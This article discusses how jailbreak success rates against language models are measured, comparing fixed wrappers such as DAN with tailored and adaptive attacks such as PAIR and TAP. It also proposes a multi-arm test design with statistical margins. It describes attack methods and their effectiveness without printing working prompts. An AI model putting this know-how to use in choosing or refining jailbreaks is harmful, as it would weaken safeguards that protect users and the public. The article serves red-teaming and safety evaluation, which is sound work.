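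The size of the lead differs greatly between the two lists of requests. The published rates average 81% against 40% on HarmBench, but 82% against 6% on AdvBench. On GPT-4o, PAIR succeeded on 65% of the HarmBench requests and only 2% of the AdvBench ones. Different judges scored the two lists, so the requests, the scoring or both could explain the difference. Even the smaller lead, about 40 points, is large, and it favours the attack that does not adjust its prompts after a refusal.

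Many-shot also did better than PAIR on two of the three commercial models, but it failed completely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A tester who tried only that model would dismiss an attack that looks strong on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

He and Li also had a coding agent build their attack five times from a general description. With GPT-4 as the judge, these versions had average success rates between 72% and 75% on the three commercial models. The standard deviation between versions was 10 to 13 points, compared with 2 to 5 points when they repeated their own version. The design therefore worked in different wordings, but a single wording's success rate could be well above or below the average.

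#### One unchanged template on 23 models

In a forum post, an independent researcher described putting 179 requests about weapons and hacking into a single, simpler template and sending them to 23 models from seven companies, without changing the template for any model. Even though only answers with the highest possible harm score counted as successes, success rates were between 84% and 100% on the nine most vulnerable models.

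Those nine were selected after the results were known. The median success rate was 34% across the 21 models the researcher tested with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The template never succeeded on three of the newer Claude models but succeeded every time on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was not tuned to each model, and it was a new combination of techniques that were all already public.

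This template is clear evidence that a fixed frame can be a strong attack on many models, but its performance varied so much between models that its average is a poor guide to how well it works on any one of them.

### Uniform, outdated and unoptimised

People who call a wrapper "generic" may mean that it is uniform (its text is the same for every request), outdated (developers have had time to train models or filters against it) or unoptimised (nobody has compared it with alternatives on the target model or revised it to work better there). The DAN persona in Franco's tests was all three, so we can't tell from its low success rate which of these made it weak. CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were uniform across user tasks, but they were new and optimised.

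The loss from a weak wrapper and the loss from uniformity can add up. Let α(*w*) be the chance that the tester's wrapper *w* breaks a randomly chosen request. Let *w*\* be the best wrapper for that model in some collection, and let *U* be the chance that at least one wrapper in the collection breaks the request. Then

*U* − α(*w*) = [α(*w*\*) − α(*w*)] + [*U* − α(*w*\*)].

The first bracket is what the tester loses by using a weak wrapper, and the second is what an attacker loses by using even the best wrapper for every request. Suppose the tester's old wrapper breaks one of ten requests, the best wrapper in the collection breaks four, and seven fall to at least one wrapper. The total shortfall is 60 percentage points, with 30 from the poor choice of wrapper and 30 from using the same wrapper for every request. Replacing the old wrapper with the best one would halve the shortfall without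 any tailoring.

On gpt-oss-20b, the first bracket was probably large, since choosing better among existing jailbreaks raised success from 6% to 49%. The second is harder to measure because *U* assumes a perfect choice for each request. The gains from tailoring in Franco's tests also suggest that prompts written for individual requests might succeed on some requests where every wrapper in the collection fails.

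The effect of a prompt's age is also difficult to isolate. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from public sources but rewrote the text, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show how much less effective the old wording would have been. Comparing a public wrapper with several new versions of the same structure and similar length would come closer to measuring that.

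In the same tests, the expert's combinations of techniques met FAR.AI's standard of more than 75% success in at least one dangerous field far more often than random combinations did. They were also more likely to work in several fields. The expert had not adjusted these reusable attacks to a particular model or field, so the improvement came from general knowledge of which techniques work well together. Fitting them to one model might have raised their success rates further.

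Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations. That is encouraging, but the test was static. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests carried out with most of the leading developers, Davies reports that his team found reusable jailbreaks in every frontier model it examined, although finding them had become much harder. The systems he mentions, such as GPT-5, are older than the four that resisted FAR.AI's attacks.

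A 75% threshold also excludes attacks that work on only a minority of requests. Franco's TAP search still succeeded against Fable 5 on about 5% of the requests in a different, broader list. A developer can therefore block every reusable attack in a test like FAR.AI's and still have a model with weaknesses that appear only when someone works on one request at a time.

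## Attacker effort and the design of a large test

How much those weaknesses matter depends on the attacker. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum is using an old fixed wrapper, so a test built from public wrappers represents that person well. A persistent amateur may spend an evening rephrasing a refused question. A domain expert can do the same and also knows which details of an answer matter. Anyone who can run an attacker model can have it write the prompts for a few cents or dollars per request. No single success rate describes all four, so a tester has to choose which attacker to imitate or run several kinds of attack.

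### What ordinary users try

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied 2.22 million real conversations with chatbots. Most came from two large public collections of everyday use, with smaller sets from hacking events and a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. The study compared a sample of about 104,000 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a program could compress the text.

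Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than other conversations. Only three of 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference, and the largest difference was in length. Excluding ties, a random user message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. If so, simple wrappers might represent most real attackers quite well.

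Their definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion much weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. They scored both sides of each conversation for toxic language. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's score was above 0.5, and as a success if the assistant's was too, whatever the user intended. Swearing at a chatbot therefore counts as a jailbreak attempt, even if the reply is polite. The definition also treats a conversation as normal when a user invents a courteous reason to ask about lock X and gets full instructions. Carefully tailored prompts are therefore likely to end up in the comparison group, which could hide a real difference in complexity.

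The measures also describe only the finished text, but an expert may need hours to find a 30-word question. The study is good evidence that toxic messages resemble other messages, but weak evidence about how much effort attackers make.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed attackers directly in an older experiment, *Don't Listen To Me*. They asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story, with as many tries as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices and half as more expert, and half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Most novices (39 of 46) began with the plain request, which never worked. Many then invented disguises for it. Most experts imitated known jailbreaks, and their disguises were less varied than the novices'. The experts got detailed answers more often, but many novices succeeded too. ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference.

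The experiment used one fairly mild request and a model from 2023, so it can't show how often amateurs succeed today. It does suggest that amateurs invent prompts as well as copying them, so a test made only of public wrappers would miss part of what they do. Yu and colleagues also collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and similar sources. The prompts averaged 293 words, which is long for a chat message and another reason to doubt that toxicity scores pick out typical jailbreaks.

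A program then revised 766 of the participants' failed prompts up to 100 times each, and 729 of them (95%) eventually worked. The number of tries could explain this, since a constant 3% chance of success per try would produce about 95% in 100 tries. Whatever the explanation, an attacker with a failed prompt and a program to revise it could usually get the story.

### Hours, dollars and computation

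Recent estimates of the effort behind a jailbreak are hard to combine because they use different units. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, estimates that finding a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 in the model's weakest field, hacking. The tests found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate of more than $14,000 for those models is a lower bound, and such a jailbreak may not exist.

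These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it. They are also for an attack that works on most requests in a field, so they aren't comparable with the cost of a search such as TAP, which starts again for every request.

The time experts need varies just as widely. Davies says that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm on the same model. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few fields. In a 30-minute test, human attackers would probably fail to break the biological safeguards and find the others nearly useless. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that human attackers fully defeated one of Anthropic's defences only once in more than 3,700 hours, before an automated attack also defeated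 it. That total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it isn't an estimate of how long the next success would take.

Computation is a more uniform measure of attacker effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations that an attack uses to run the target, the attacker model and the judge. They plotted the share of requests for which the attack succeeded against the average number of operations per request. They call the point where this curve reaches 50% the compute to 50% risk.

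On each try, one of the attacks picks at random from eight fixed templates, several of which use role play. The table compares it with PAIR on three small open models, using 200 requests and at most ten responses per request. The last two columns are in trillions of operations.

| Target model | Broken by templates | Broken by PAIR | Compute to 50%, templates | Compute to 50%, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
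| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 21.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 97% | 22.8 | 38.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version) | 67% | 75% | 40.9 | 79.9 |

PAIR broke more requests in the end, but the templates reached the halfway point with less computation. An attacker with little computing power might prefer the templates, and one who wants an answer to a particular request might prefer PAIR.

The absolute numbers are doubtful. By the paper's own formula and text lengths, a single call to its judge would take at least 29 trillion operations, which exceeds two of the totals in the table. If judging really takes that much computation, the templates' advantage could be smaller or disappear. The curves are still useful. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B looked safer than a version with extra safety training at low computing budgets and less safe at high ones, and a rate at any single budget would not have shown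 this reversal.

### What developers and official testers run

In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues give every target model the same fixed prompts and a single try, so that results are comparable between models and releases. They keep the attacks secret to stop developers from training on them, and test only open-weight models, partly so that they can control who keeps a record of the prompts.

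Role play and templates were the most effective category in their results, producing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average. Encodings and small changes to the text produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Fixed role-play frames can therefore still be effective in some settings, although the DAN persona did poorly on recent Claude models.

FAR.AI's test is also static, to limit costs. Timm and colleagues say that an adaptive search is affordable for a handful of prompts but not for 1,500 combinations of techniques and hundreds of requests. They note that static attacks tend to stop improving against the most robust models, while adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against them. The test is therefore least informative about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two latest models that it failed to break.

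Government testers have more reason to tailor their attacks. UK AISI expects attackers to become more sophisticated as safeguards improve, and it develops strong attacks so that companies can prepare for them. CAISI took a similar approach when it tailored its attacks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers use both kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports standard tests of harmful requests separately from attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards. In the standard tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. These findings are compatible because they concern different requests, safeguards and attackers. The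 results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that a simple test could have picked up some of the decline that Franco found with persuasive prompts, though the standard tests may not have used any wrappers.

Adaptive attacks are easier to find in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection. Another Anthropic system card lists tests against "adaptive attackers" and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from 200-attempt campaigns that used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and describes mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users.

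Readers can't easily compare these results across companies. There is no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic points out in a proposal for one. Outside tests with a common method help, but their results also depend on the kind of attack. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, found that attacks over several turns succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every leading model it tested.

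### How many requests a test needs

If an attack breaks a share *p* of *n* independently chosen requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a rate of 8% on 300 requests, this is 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. The formula fails when nothing succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of no successes. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

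*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

With 300 requests, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of 1%.

| Requests | Margin for a rate of 8% | Highest plausible rate after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 3.1 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 0.3% |
| 7,826 | 0.6 points | 0.04% |

The last row is the number of requests in Franco's study. Dividing a list into categories makes the estimate for each category much less precise. If 300 requests are split evenly across ten kinds of harm, each kind has 30, and zero successes in one of them is still consistent with a true success rate as high as 9.5%. MLCommons has 24 requests for each kind of harm, and Maple and colleagues decided not to publish individual models' results by kind of harm until they can give margins of error.

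Sending more prompts for the same requests helps less than it appears to. Suppose a tester collects 20 responses for each of 300 requests, and the correlation between outcomes on the same request is 0.5. In estimating an average rate over responses, the 6,000 responses are worth only

6,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 571

independent ones. To generalise to other requests, the tester mainly needs more requests.

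These margins don't include the judge's mistakes. On responses that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because if the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, the measured unsafe rate would be at least that high. Even under attack, it was only about half that. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most, so a tester can't use the judge's error rates on them to correct the results.

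### Frozen wrappers and a versioned attacker

A large test can keep the control of fixed wrappers and still show what a more determined attacker would get. One way is to add people, and rules for repeating the test on later models, to the comparison proposed earlier, which uses 20 responses per request for each kind of attack. Each kind of attack is one arm of the test, and every arm uses the same judge. People use 100 of the 400 requests to choose wrappers and fix faults in the attacker model's instructions, and nobody adjusts anything after seeing results on the other 300.

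| Arm | What the target receives for each request | What stays the same in later releases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The unchanged request, 20 times | Everything |
| Frozen wrappers | 20 wrappers, once each | Everything |
| Tailored | 20 prompts, all written without feedback | The attacker model and its instructions |
| Adaptive | Up to 20 prompts, revised after each response | The attacker model and its instructions |
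| Human | Up to 20 prompts, on 60 of the requests | The instructions and time limits |

The first prompt in the tailored arm gives the one-shot result. The four automated arms need at most 24,000 responses per target model. A firm limit keeps down costs like those that made Franco abandon a PAIR run, and would still capture early successes like TAP's.

Wrappers can be chosen without running every combination on every request. FAR.AI first tried every combination on eight requests per field, then tried those that succeeded on at least half of them on 24 others, and ran only the combinations that passed both screens on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen 97% of the time. Screening 1,500 combinations on four models in this way took about 240,000 conversations, compared with 2.16 million for the full list. However, the final 72 apparently included the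 requests used for screening, which slightly favours attacks that succeeded by chance in the early screens. The design here avoids that problem by using 300 held-out requests.

#### Changing the attacker model

The fixed wrappers let a tester compare this year's model with last year's, but a developer may train on them in the meantime. The tailored prompts are less exposed to this because the same attacker model can write new ones for every release, using the same method. This only works if the tester keeps a copy of the attacker model, which rules out a commercial model that its owner may change or withdraw.

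Sooner or later the attacker model will be out of date and the tester will want a better one. Replacing it at the same time as the target would mix the two effects, as in Franco's results for Fable 5.1. The remedy is to run both attackers on both targets once. With made-up success rates, the result might be:

| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Old target** | 5% | 9% |
| **New target** | 8% | 14% |

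With the attacker held constant, the target became 3 or 5 points easier to break. Comparing 5% with 14% would put the increase at 9 points, because that comparison also changes the attacker.

The attacker model and the judge should not also be targets. MLCommons has this rule but accidentally broke it by testing Qwen2.5-7B, which one attack also used to write prompts. Maple and colleagues noticed only after collecting the responses. They kept the model in but warned that the overlap may have made it look less safe.

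#### People in the loop

The human arm is meant to find attacks that the attacker model misses, as people did in Nasr and colleagues' competition. It is too small to give a precise success rate, since a rate of 30% on 60 requests has a margin of error of about 12 points. Domain experts and amateurs should work on the same 60 requests, and the tester should record their time as well as their responses. At 30 minutes per request, each group would need 30 hours. Given Davies's figures, a few requests in the best-protected fields should get a full working day.

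People also have to check the judge, because its false successes add up over 20 tries. For each request, they should review the responses the judge accepted until they find a real success. They should also review a random sample of rejected responses from each arm.

### The success-against-budget curve

The main result of each arm is a curve. If *t*ᵢ is the number of responses needed to break request *i*, the success rate within *k* responses is

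*S*(*k*) = (number of requests with *t*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

The adaptive arm has a natural order, because each prompt depends on the one before. In the plain, frozen and tailored arms the order is arbitrary, and a lucky one would make the curve rise too early. The tester can average over all possible orders instead. If *b* of the 20 prompts for a request succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one of them is

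1 − C(20 − *b*, *k*) / C(20, *k*),

where C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*. With two successful prompts out of 20, for example, five tries would find one 45% of the time. Averaging this chance over all requests gives *S*(*k*).

The result might look like this, again with made-up percentages:

| Responses allowed | Plain | Frozen wrappers | Tailored | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
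| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 19 |
| 20 | 3 | 14 | 22 | 36 |

The average wrapper understates the success of a tailored prompt by 5 points when the attacker has one try. Wrappers understate the success of an attacker who has 20 tries and learns from refusals by 22 points. Tailoring accounts for 8 of those points and feedback for the other 14. The wrappers add 11 points to what repeating the plain request would achieve. The tailored and adaptive arms should start at about the same rate, because the same attacker model writes the first prompt in both without feedback. A large difference on the first try would point to a fault in the test.

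The 8-point difference needs a margin of its own. Suppose that after 20 responses both arms have broken 30 of the 300 requests, the wrappers alone another 12 and the tailored prompts alone another 36. The paired standard error is

√(12 + 36 − (36 − 12)² / 300) / 300 ≈ 2.3 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. A test of this size could show that tailoring helped, but not whether it helped a little or a lot. Part of the uncertainty is also missing from this interval, because another attacker model, or the same one with different instructions, would have written different prompts. When He and Li had a coding agent rebuild their attack five times, the versions differed by far more than repeated runs of one version. Running the tailored arm with two or three attacker models would show how far the result depends on the writer.

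A second set of curves should put attacker effort on the horizontal axis, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, measured in computation or dollars for the automated arms and in hours for people. This measure should exclude the resources used by a judge that only scores the responses afterwards.

### What the design cannot control

The gap between the frozen and tailored arms may widen over the years simply because developers have seen the wrappers. Adding a few new wrappers to each release would give only a rough idea of this effect, because they may be better or worse written than the old ones. Adding 100 new requests to each release would show whether the target has learned the old list, if the new requests are about as hard as the old ones.

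When testing commercial models, the tester can't be sure which model gave the response. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the system falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when classifiers detect a cybersecurity request. A jailbreak that succeeds on such a request may therefore have succeeded against the older model. This doesn't affect estimates of what users can get from the product, but it does affect tests of whether Fable 5 itself has become safer. Developers can also change a filter between two arms of the same test, so the tester should run both arms over the same period, in random order.

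Testing conditions also differ from those of a real attack. A tester with the developer's permission can send hundreds of suspicious prompts, but an ordinary user who did so might lose their account. The test's requests are a guess at what attackers want, and conversation logs sorted by toxicity can't be used to determine how often attackers actually make each request.

Equal limits on responses make the arms comparable, but real attackers have no such limit, and a program can send thousands of prompts while a person would give up after 20. Continuing the adaptive arm to 1,000 responses on 30 of the requests would show whether the curve keeps rising past its last point, although with so few requests the margin of error would be as much as 18 percentage points.
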